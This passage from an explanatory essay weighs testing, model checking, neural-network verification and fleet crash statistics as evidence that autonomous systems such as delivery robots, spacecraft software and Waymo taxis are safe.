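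Both results favour Gat, but planted errors are usually small changes to one line of code and may well be easier to trigger than errors engineers make by accident. NIST notes in its collection of failure data that researchers planted the errors in one aircraft collision-avoidance study, while those in the other studies occurred naturally.

### Learned components

Many autonomous systems now recognise pedestrians and vehicles with a neural network, a program that engineers train on large numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. This weakens Gat's argument because the tester can no longer find the classes by reading the code.

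The aviation standard for testing life-critical software requires, among other things, tests showing that each condition in each of the program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. NIST says that this standard is difficult if not impossible to apply to a neural network, since the network's behaviour depends on connections formed in training and not on decisions that a programmer wrote. The explanation for the interaction rule fails for the same reason. It relies on a short chain of "if" statements leading to a faulty line, and a neural network may not have a faulty line.

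A tester can still group the pictures by what she sees in them. She may treat pedestrians in dark coats at dusk as one class, test five and find that the robot detects them all. It might then miss a sixth, whose coat blends into the hedge behind him. If she adds the background as a factor, the next miss may depend on posture or a half-open umbrella. She could read the speed controller's code to check whether her list of factors was complete, but she has no comparable check for the network.

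*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, describes the idea that most failures involve few factors as an assumption of the method. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers must first reduce continuous quantities, such as distance, to a finite number of values. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) avoid some of this by using covering arrays for factors with distinct values and an automatic search for failures among the continuous ones. The tester no longer has to guess the critical distance, but still has to think of distance as a factor.

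NIST's example illustrates this difficulty. A car driving itself crashed fatally after a combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Four is within the limit of six, so NIST presents the crash as a case for combinatorial testing. But the investigators knew which four factors to name because the crash had already happened. A covering array would have included the combination only if someone had already listed all four factors, with suitable levels for each.

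The NIST researchers supply the best evidence for Gat's argument but do not share his conclusion. They say that testing and formal methods are even harder to apply to autonomous systems than to ordinary ones, and that assuring systems with neural networks is an unsolved problem. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) claim only that combinatorial ideas can add confidence.

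### Long encounters

The failure counts are also weak evidence about events that unfold over time. Kuhn and colleagues caution that their method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, because a single test can include many combinations of settings but few sequences.

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten decisions on a trip and 20 factors can change between them. If the tester treats each factor at each decision as separate, she has 200 factors and about 35 million three-way combinations. But the number of tests in a covering array grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so if failures depended on just three of the 200, accounting for the trip's history would add little to her work.

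Some encounters with people don't fit this pattern. When the robot and a pedestrian meet on a narrow pavement, both may step to the same side, then both to the other, and so on. If the robot stops sidestepping and drives forward after the fifth mirrored step, the failure depends on all five. The tester also can't choose the pedestrian's steps freely, because the pedestrian is reacting to the robot.

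A designer might reduce the whole back-and-forth to one class by making the robot stop and wait after two failed attempts to pass. Gat's method would then work again, but only because the designer had foreseen the problem and the robot could recognise it.

The Remote Agent's deadlock shows another limit of Gat's argument. The agent's threads could run in two orders, which make only two classes, but the testers could not choose which one a test would exercise. Gat's argument addresses the number of situations, but not the testers' loss of control or the stricter target.

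### What would settle the question

Engineers could resolve part of the dispute by measuring whether the failures of real autonomous systems cluster in a few classes that people can describe. A company with a large fleet of delivery robots could write down its factors and levels before the first trip. Analysts would then assign each failure to one of the resulting classes, or record that it fitted none. If the first 500 failures fell into twenty classes and the next 500 added only one more, Gat would be right about that robot. If every tenth failure still needed a new class, the list would be missing something important, however few factors each failure involved.

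The company would have to settle the list in advance, because after an accident people can nearly always find a few factors that describe it. It would also need the same records for remotely driven robots, including the drivers' mistakes, to find out whether autonomy had made the failures harder to classify.

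## The case for exhaustive checking of simplified models

In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified model of the system, and a program called a model checker searches every state the model can reach for one that violates a requirement. Testers who sort situations into classes must judge where a program's behaviour changes, but an exhaustive search doesn't require that judgement. The model checker also controls which thread runs next, so it can try every order in which the threads might act, including those that almost never occur on a test bench.

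### A robot about to move off

Suppose that the delivery robot is waiting at a kerb. A very small model of it has three components with two states each:

| Component | States | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Clear or blocked | Someone may step in front of the robot while its wheels are stopped, and may leave at any time |
| Software | Wait or go | Changes from "wait" to "go" if the pavement is clear |
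| Wheels | Stopped or rolling | Start rolling if the software is at "go" |

The model assumes that nobody steps in front of a moving robot, and it leaves out the rest of the trip. The property to check is that the wheels never roll while the pavement is blocked. From the starting state, the model checker applies every permitted change, then does the same from each new state:

| Round | New states |
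|---|---|
| Start | Clear, wait, stopped |
| 1 | Blocked, wait, stopped; clear, go, stopped |
| 2 | Blocked, go, stopped; clear, go, rolling |
| 3 | **Blocked, go, rolling** |

The model checker records the states it has visited, so it doesn't loop forever when a pedestrian keeps stepping on and off the pavement. In the third round of its search, it finds a violation and prints the run that led there, called a counterexample. In this run, the software detects a clear pavement and switches to "go", a pedestrian steps in front, and the wheels start.

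An engineer can repair the robot by making the check and the start a single step that nothing can interrupt. The model checker then finds only three reachable states and stops because no change leads to a new one. None of the three violates the property, which proves that it holds for every run of the model, however long.

A tester with a real robot might never see the original fault. If the gap between the check and the start lasts a millisecond, and somebody steps out once a minute on average, about one start in 60,000 goes wrong.

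### State explosion

Three components with two states each have 2³ = 8 combinations, of which the first version of the robot can reach six. In general, n components with k states each have kⁿ combinations. A valve that may be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed has four states, so ten valves have about a million combinations and fifty have 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰. Engineers call this growth "state explosion".

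Pecheur wrote in 2000 that the best tools could handle several million states. Faster computers help little, because one that lists states a thousand times as fast can check a system with only five more valves. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid listing every state.

A symbolic model checker uses one logical formula to describe many states. In the first version of the robot, the formula "the wheels are stopped or the software is at go" covers all six reachable states. The checker combines the formula for the states found so far with a formula for the permitted changes to get the states one step further on. It repeats this until the set stops growing, then checks whether the set contains any forbidden states.

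The checker stores each formula as a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that merges branches when they continue identically. Suppose a formula requires twenty lamps on the left to match twenty lamps on the right. If the question about each left lamp is followed by the one about its partner, the chart needs 60 questions to describe about a million permitted states. If the questions about all the left lamps come first, the chart needs separate branches for their different patterns and grows to more than a million questions. Pecheur and Simmons (2000) explain in *From Livingstone to SMV* that computing time depends on the number of variables and the complexity of the formulas, and only indirectly on the number of states. In the worst case, the diagrams still grow exponentially.

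With partial-order reduction, when two steps don't affect each other or the property being checked, the checker needs to try only one order because the result is the same either way. Ten independent threads of ten steps each can be in 11¹⁰ combinations of positions, about 26 billion, but following a single order takes the checker through only 101 of them. The saving shrinks as threads share more data, and threads that share data are the most likely to contain timing errors.

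A checker can use counterexamples to refine a simplified model. It can begin with a model so coarse that it permits runs the real system could never produce. For the repaired robot, this first model might leave out the battery, the route and the rule about when the wheels may start. The checker then finds a "collision" in which the wheels start with someone in front. It checks this run against the detailed model of the robot, finds that the missing rule forbids it, adds that rule and searches again. The second search finds no violation, so the model never has to include the battery or the route. The result also holds for the detailed model, because the coarse model permits everything the detailed one can do.

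### Five errors in the Remote Agent's executive

A NASA group used a model checker called Spin to find an error in the Remote Agent's executive two years before an identical error stopped the agent in flight. The executive lets a task lock a condition it depends on, such as the camera being switched on, so that no other task can change it. A background process, the daemon, wakes whenever the table of locks or the record of the spacecraft's state changes, and checks that the two agree.

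In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe reducing about 3,000 lines of program to a 500-line model with only a few tasks and conditions. They checked the model against two requirements: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it must stop. Spin typically searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states for each version of the model, in half a second to twenty seconds.

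The group found five errors through the search. One violated the requirement about releasing locks, three violated the requirement about stopping tasks, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The error that later recurred in flight resembles the delivery robot's error. The daemon checks for new events and goes to sleep if it finds none. If a fault occurs after the check but before the daemon is asleep, the daemon misses the signal and stays asleep. Another error arose because the programmers had protected every part of a task against interruption except the release of the lock.

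Building the model took far longer than checking it. Pecheur reports about 1.5 work-months of modelling and less than a week of checking. Havelund and colleagues report twelve person-weeks of modelling over six calendar weeks, roughly twice as much labour. In both accounts, most of the work went into understanding the program and deciding what to leave out.

The executive's developers believed that testing would not have found the serious errors. This is hard to check, but the flight supports it, because it exposed the same error in a neighbouring part of the executive after more than 300 hours of system-level testing had missed it.

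After the flight failure, the group tried to find the cause over a weekend, without contact with the people debugging the spacecraft. Some members read the code and picked out suspicious sections. Others took three hours to write a two-page Java program that modelled how two of the tasks interacted. A tool translated the program for Spin, which reproduced the deadlock.

This weekend exercise is weaker evidence than the 1997 study, because the group already knew that the executive had stopped, and someone had to find the suspicious code by eye before the group could use Spin on it. In 1997 nobody knew about the errors beforehand. But the earlier study also shows a gap in the method. It covered only the code that the group had modelled, and the same mistake survived in neighbouring code.

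### A fuel plant with 10⁵⁵ states

NASA's Kennedy Space Center was developing a control system for a plant that would make rocket fuel from the Martian atmosphere. The system used Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis program, which works out what has failed by comparing sensor readings with a model of the equipment. The model describes how every tank, valve and sensor behaves in each of its normal and faulty modes. Pecheur and Reid Simmons wrote a program that translates such models for SMV, a symbolic model checker.

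In 2000 the plant's model had about 10⁵⁰ states, and SMV could check it in less than a minute once the variables were in a suitable order. A later version had 7.16 × 10⁵⁵ reachable states, according to *Symbolic Model Checking of Domain Models for Autonomous Spacecrafts* (Pecheur, 2001). Listing them at a billion a second would take about 2 × 10³⁹ years. SMV took 29 seconds to confirm that the plant could enter all 163 of its components' modes.

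The standard version of SMV ran out of memory on this model. The successful version first removed every variable whose value followed from the others, which cut the number of yes-or-no variables from 588 to 379.

Pecheur and Simmons report that the 2000 model could reach every state within three transitions, which also made it easier to check. Valves and tanks don't follow a long program, and any component may fail at any moment, so a few steps can lead to almost any combination of component states. A symbolic search of such a model finishes after about three rounds, provided the formulas stay short. A checker that lists states one at a time gains little, since it still has to visit them all. On a small model of a robot's planning rules, SMV took 0.05 seconds, while Spin and a similar tool took about 30 seconds.

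A 64-bit counter that goes up by one at each step has far fewer states than the fuel plant, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but takes far more steps to reach them all. Although a short formula such as "the counter is at most 500" can describe the states reached after 500 steps, a search that advances one step per round needs 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rounds, which would take almost 600 years at a billion rounds a second. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to whether engineers can check a system. They also need to know how many steps it takes to reach the furthest state, and whether short formulas can describe the sets of states along the way.

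This weakens Dahm's argument from "near-infinite state systems", but it doesn't refute the more careful claim that autonomy makes verification harder, because an autonomous system may well be both large and deep. The delivery robot's histories, for example, build up over a whole trip.

The fuel plant's results are also limited, because SMV checked only Livingstone's model of the equipment. It found an error in how the model described flow, and in the Deep Space One model it found several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed. These checks don't establish that Livingstone will diagnose every fault correctly. Some faults can't be diagnosed immediately from the sensors. For example, a closed valve and a valve that is stuck closed both let nothing through.

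### Reducing the cost of the model

Livingstone's models were already simplified descriptions, so engineers using its translator avoided the weeks of modelling that the Spin study had needed. Someone usually has to simplify ordinary programs before they can be checked exhaustively.

Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs*, avoid much of this work by checking a spacecraft's design before anyone has written its software. At the German Aerospace Center, engineers from different disciplines draft a satellite together in sessions of about four hours. They describe each part by its modes and the permitted switches between them, and add rules forbidding combinations such as unfolding the solar panels inside the launcher. The researchers' software translates the description for several model checkers and looks for deadlocks and for livelocks, in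 which the parts keep acting without making progress. It reduces the search using only automatic methods, since the designers are not verification experts.

The researchers built a model of a satellite to which they could add parts and different kinds of messages, to find out how large a design could become before the checks were too slow. They describe the results as promising for early design. A check at this stage can prevent expensive mistakes, but it can't detect errors that programmers introduce later, such as a missing critical section.

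### Proofs about neural networks

A verifier can use the structure of a neural network even though the network has no rules for an engineer to read. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), each of which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. If the sum is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it is "off" and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. Each pattern of on and off units therefore forms a class in Gat's sense, which a program can find without human judgement.

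Suppose that a tiny network with two units sets the delivery robot's speed v, in metres per second, from the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,d-1) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,d-3)$$

The speed v must not exceed 1 for any distance from 0 to 10. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 9 and the second's between 0 and 7, so v lies between −3.5 and 4.5. This range is correct but too wide to show whether v can exceed 1, because the method ignores that both units respond to the same distance.

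The verifier can instead split the problem by which units are on. Up to 1 metre, both units are off and v is 0. Between 1 and 3 metres, only the first is on, and v rises steadily from 0 to 1. Beyond 3 metres, both are on and v stays at 1. The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, is impossible, so these three short calculations prove the requirement for every distance.

The number of patterns can double with every unit, so three hundred units can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some method might avoid checking them one by one, but there is reason to doubt that any method is fast for every network, because deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check once found.

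The proof shows that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Take n yes-or-no choices and m conditions, each of which is met if at least one of three listed answers is given. Represent each choice by an input x between 0 (no) and 1 (yes), and use 1 − x where a condition asks for "no". If a condition's three values are a, b and c, build the quantity

$$1-\max(0,\,1-a-b-c)$$

which is 1 when the condition is met. To rule out answers such as "half yes", add for each choice

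$$\max(0,\,2x-1)+\max(0,\,1-2x)$$

which reaches 1 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these quantities can reach m + n only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. In the other direction, if someone names the pattern of units for a suspected violation, a computer can check it quickly, because the network is linear within that pattern.

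Useful proofs are still possible despite this result, as they are despite the worst case for decision diagrams. If the obstacle is known to be between 5 and 10 metres away, both units in the example are always on, and a single calculation is enough. In a network with 300 units, quickly computed bounds might show whether 280 of them are on or off for a narrow range of inputs, leaving 20 undecided units with about a million possible patterns. The amount of computation depends on the number of undecided units as well as the size of the network, so a proof about a small range of inputs can be practical when one about all inputs is not.

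### From one decision to a whole journey

A safe output at one moment does not guarantee safe driving, because each decision changes the situation for the next. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of situations forward in time. Suppose the robot starts between 9 and 10 metres from a wall and chooses a new speed every second. It moves at 1 metre per second at first, so after seven seconds it is between 2 and 3 metres away. From then on, its distance after each second is half the previous distance plus half a metre, so it keeps slowing down and never comes closer than 1 metre.

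A careless calculation can predict a collision that would never happen. If the verifier records only that the distance is between 2 and 3 metres and the speed between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, she must allow for the nearest robot moving at the highest speed, although the network would never set that speed at that distance. Her estimate of the possible distances grows from 2–3 metres to 1–2.5, then to 0.25–2.5, and after one more second it includes a collision. Tracking how speed depends on distance removes the false alarm but takes more computing. In real systems with many variables, much of the skill is in deciding which of these relationships to track.

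*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such methods on an underwater robot that follows pipes and cables. A neural network labels the parts of the robot's sonar images. Researchers have verified properties of this network and some parts of the full control loop. They also repeat reachability calculations while the robot operates, to account for currents and other disturbances. The robot's uncertain surroundings and its incomplete view of them remain open problems.

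The report lists neural-network verification among the methods for only one of its eleven case studies, this underwater robot, and machine learning is not central to eight of them. The studies come from a workshop, not an industry survey, but they suggest that researchers still find it easier to verify autonomous systems whose decisions follow written rules. Farrell and colleagues also write that explicit reasoning is often easier to verify, but that machine learning typically handles larger problems better.

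### Verifying a robotic grasp

Another case study concerns a spacecraft that removes debris from orbit. It uses a camera to find a suitable place to grip a piece of debris, grabs it with a robotic arm and pulls it closer without a collision. The software already existed when the researchers began to verify it.

They wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning, including requirements for the camera's three-dimensional picture of the target, the choice of the best grasping point, the place of contact and the force of the grip. For the static part of the verification, they used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The programmer states what each piece of code may assume and must guarantee, and the tool tries to prove that the guarantee follows, rather than searching states one by one. Such a proof can cover data of any size, whereas a model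 checker usually needs a fixed limit.

The researchers also ran the system in simulation and on a physical test bench, with monitors checking for violations. The monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. The physical tests also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation, because the hardware had limitations that the simulation lacked. The proofs relied on the same kind of assumption about the equipment, so they could not have found these problems.

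### What the proofs depend on

Every proof of this kind is about a model, which may differ from the real system. Pecheur gives the example of a property that holds for four components but fails for five. Havelund and colleagues simplified the executive without proving that their simplifications preserved its errors, so they may have removed some. Every error they found in the model was also in the program. An engineer can check a counterexample against the real code, so it is more reliable than a clean result, which may only mean that the model left out the fault.

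Pecheur accepts that model checking, like testing, raises confidence without giving absolute proof. He argues that model checking covers a much larger and measurable part of the system's behaviour at lower cost, and that engineers should use both. They can use model checking to look for timing errors early, then concentrate their tests of the finished program on details that the model omits. This is a good defence of model checking as a way to find bugs, but it doesn't give a regulator a guarantee for the whole system.

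Whole systems also remain too large to check in one piece. Pecheur estimated that in a complete model of the fuel plant's controller, the simulated equipment would have about 10⁵⁵ states, and Livingstone, which stores earlier steps, would multiply the total by another 10⁵⁵ for each step stored. He therefore assumed that Livingstone's reasoning is correct and checked only the model it reasons from. Engineers can instead run the real program under a test driver that controls the timing and the faults and returns to each branching point to try the alternatives. This avoids translation errors, but it is so slow that they have to limit it to a few typical scenarios.

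For the delivery robot, defenders of proof would verify the parts separately and connect the results. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, and one proof shows that the detector takes at most 0.2 seconds to report any pedestrian within 3 metres. A second proof relies on this result to show that the software commands the brakes within another 0.1 seconds, and a third shows that the brakes stop the robot within 1 metre. The robot then travels at most 0.45 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so it stops more than 1.5 metres short of a pedestrian who stands still. If each part has 1,000 states, checking the three separately involves 3,000 states instead of a billion combined states.

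Engineers can realistically prove the guarantee about the software, and they can measure the brakes on a test bench. The detector is much harder to verify, because nobody can write a formula that specifies which camera images contain a pedestrian. A verifier can prove that slightly brightening a particular image doesn't change the detector's output, but that proof doesn't cover an image of another pedestrian in a different coat.

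One group of researchers worked around the problem by model checking the rules that a domestic robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire uses to choose its actions. Another group, working on a factory robot that hands table legs to a person, combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others. These methods can catch wrong decisions and wrong assumptions, but they do not prove that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly. The proof that the delivery robot stops in time still depends on its detector, and engineers can find out how often the detector misses a pedestrian only by measuring it.

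## The case for counting failures in operation

The most direct way to find out how often a detector misses pedestrians is to operate the robot among them and count the misses. Unlike a proof, this method needs no model, because the pedestrians, the rain and the brakes are real. However, rare failures take a long time to count.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian on a proportion r of its trips, and one trip doesn't affect the next. The chance that n trips in a row go well is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ when r is small. Engineers commonly set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for n:

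$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot hits someone on fewer than one trip in a million, the company needs about three million trips without a collision. A robot with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. This confidence level differs from the probability that the robot meets the target, which also depends on what the company knew about the robot beforehand.

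The size of the behaviour space doesn't appear in the formula. The robot may have 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, but its trips on real streets sample them at their natural frequencies, so the company only needs to know how often a bad one occurs. The company has to assume that the failure rate stays constant, that later trips resemble the recorded ones, and that it notices every collision.

The test is also hard to pass. A robot that hits someone on average once in a million trips has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million trips without a collision. Even a robot ten times as safe would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

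### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no more deadly, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Car makers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, and that standard would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles.

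Since real cars will sometimes kill people, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how far to show that the rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers. For the last row of the table, they required an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
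|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the safer cars about 99. Counts of this size often vary by ten or more by chance, so a shorter test could easily miss the difference. If the cars were only 5 per cent better, the test would have to cover 215 billion miles.

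Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep the test short. They treated the human death rate as exactly known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Their conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" depends on a fleet of a hundred cars and on the aim of finishing the test before selling any cars.

### Hundreds of thousands of years

Aviation has a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in civil airliners. The zero-failure bound then requires three billion hours, or about 342,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Such a strict target is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a system that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of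 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. They calculated that a tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure, and that a tester running 10,000 copies together would wait 114 years. They assumed that the software has the same chance of failing on every input, and that the tester sees only its inputs and outputs. If the chance changed during a flight, the test would take even longer.

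Testing can still take too long even if engineers extrapolate from the bugs they fix. Butler and Finelli examined a program that failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet their target, and the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down in this way. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how often the new fault will cause failures. The engineers then have to run the repaired program for a long time to regain their confidence in it.

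Another proposal is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority result. If three versions failed independently, each once in a million inputs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that nobody could confirm independence for very reliable programs, because the tester would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures she wanted to avoid waiting for. Separately written versions, as on the Space Shuttle, may well make a system safer, but they don't let engineers calculate how safe it is.

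### Evidence that shortens the test

The calculation is less discouraging for some systems. Butler and Finelli show that if a program receives one input a day, and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, the waiting time they calculate falls to about 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight control, where software handles ten or more inputs a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

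The zero-failure bound also leaves out what engineers learned before the test. Suppose that proofs and earlier tests justify a 90 per cent probability that the delivery robot has no dangerous fault, and that a robot with such a fault would hit someone at least once per million trips on average. About 750,000 trips without hitting anyone would raise the probability that it has no fault to 95 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, it would take 2.9 million.

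The starting figure is the weak point. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that good engineering practice is evidence that software may be free of faults, but complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. A claim of perfection is also more plausible for a short shutdown program in a nuclear plant than for a robot that has to recognise pedestrians. Littlewood and Strigini say the limit on what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence, and they deny having set a fixed numerical limit, though other writers often supposed they had.

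Counting milder failures is a simpler way to shorten the test. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) wrote that the important measure might be crashes rather than deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. By his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, a hundred cars could cover the necessary million miles in a year.

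Crash counts work as evidence about deaths only if the proportion of crashes that are fatal is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. A car that never has minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at high speed would have a high death rate despite having few crashes. Serious injuries are a better guide than minor crashes, but it takes more miles of driving to record enough of them.

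### The record of driverless taxis

Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained person ready to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million such miles. Judging by the mileages it published for March, it drove about 50 million of them from April to June, more than Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would cover in two years.

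Waymo compares its crashes with police-recorded crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its moving taxis made contact, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
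|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01–0.15 |

The rates are Waymo's. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, the standard method for rare, independent events, using the approximate crash counts behind the rates (182, 80 and 3) and treating the human rates as exact. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Three crashes are too few to show whether the true reduction is closer to 85 or 99 per cent, but the difference between 3 and 58 is too large to be explained by chance.

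Waymo's researchers published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, with comparisons at 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the later study's reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85 per cent. If the human rate was close to the present benchmark, Waymo had about two crashes where human drivers would have had twelve, so the true reduction could have been from about 40 to 98 per cent. Additional miles have since narrowed this range considerably.

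Waymo made all of these comparisons itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has since made its own. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the IIHS examined roughly 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with an interval of about 0.24 to 0.40 based on the roughly 64 driverless crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's figure.

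The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Companies must report even slight contacts, so the researchers read 736 reports about automated vehicles and judged that 22 per cent described crashes of that kind. If the right share was twice as large, Waymo's rate would still have been about 37 per cent below the human one. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies, because those companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive without a driver.

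### Deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Its 271 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo has had at least one. The Arizona newspaper article *Data* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo taxi in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The taxi may not have been to blame, but the statistics for human drivers also include crashes that the driver didn't cause.

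The zero-failure calculation extends to fleets with a few deaths. To show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles with 95 per cent confidence, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs 578 million. If Waymo's taxis cause 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of passing at 578 million miles, by having no more than two deaths. At the pace of spring 2026, they would reach that distance in about a year and a half.

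These distances are only a guide, since the national death rate includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. They do show that part of Kalra and Paddock's argument is out of date. The formulas are still correct, but a fleet of thousands of taxis that is far safer than human drivers can demonstrate the difference in years rather than centuries. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20 per cent would still take at least 8.8 billion miles if the rate was close to the human one, which would take more than forty years at the same pace.

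### New software and new streets

Waymo's total includes miles driven by many versions of its software. A new version could in principle contain a fault that makes all the earlier miles irrelevant, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about repairs. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions about each one, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It approves each new version by other methods.

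The published totals are somewhat reassuring. Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries after about 170 million miles, and 95 per cent fewer after 271 million, which implies few if any such crashes in the last 100 million miles. However, Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until a police report confirms the serious injury, so the latest count may be slightly low.

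How much a company can learn about one software version depends on the severity of the crashes it counts. Suppose Waymo released new software every month and drove 17 million miles with each version. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, so a version as dangerous as a human driver would stand out within weeks. They would have only three or four crashes with serious injuries, so even a month without any would barely be enough to show that the version was safer than human drivers. No single version would drive far enough to make the same comparison for deaths.

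A new city raises the same difficulty. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later data for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes, but its taxis had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance on average, and none about 15 per cent of the time. By the zero-failure bound, the taxis' true rate in Atlanta could still be higher than the human rate.

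Expanding to freeways is a larger change than expanding to a new city, because cars travel faster and face different hazards. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The Arizona article notes that no Waymo vehicle had crashed at such a site in Phoenix. The company had found a problem that did not appear in its crash count and could not have appeared in its long record on city streets.

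The record also covers human help, because Waymo's taxis can ask a remote agent for information in uncommon or confusing situations. If the company reduced this help, or assigned many more taxis to each agent, the earlier miles would be weaker evidence about the new arrangement.

### Which human drivers to compare with

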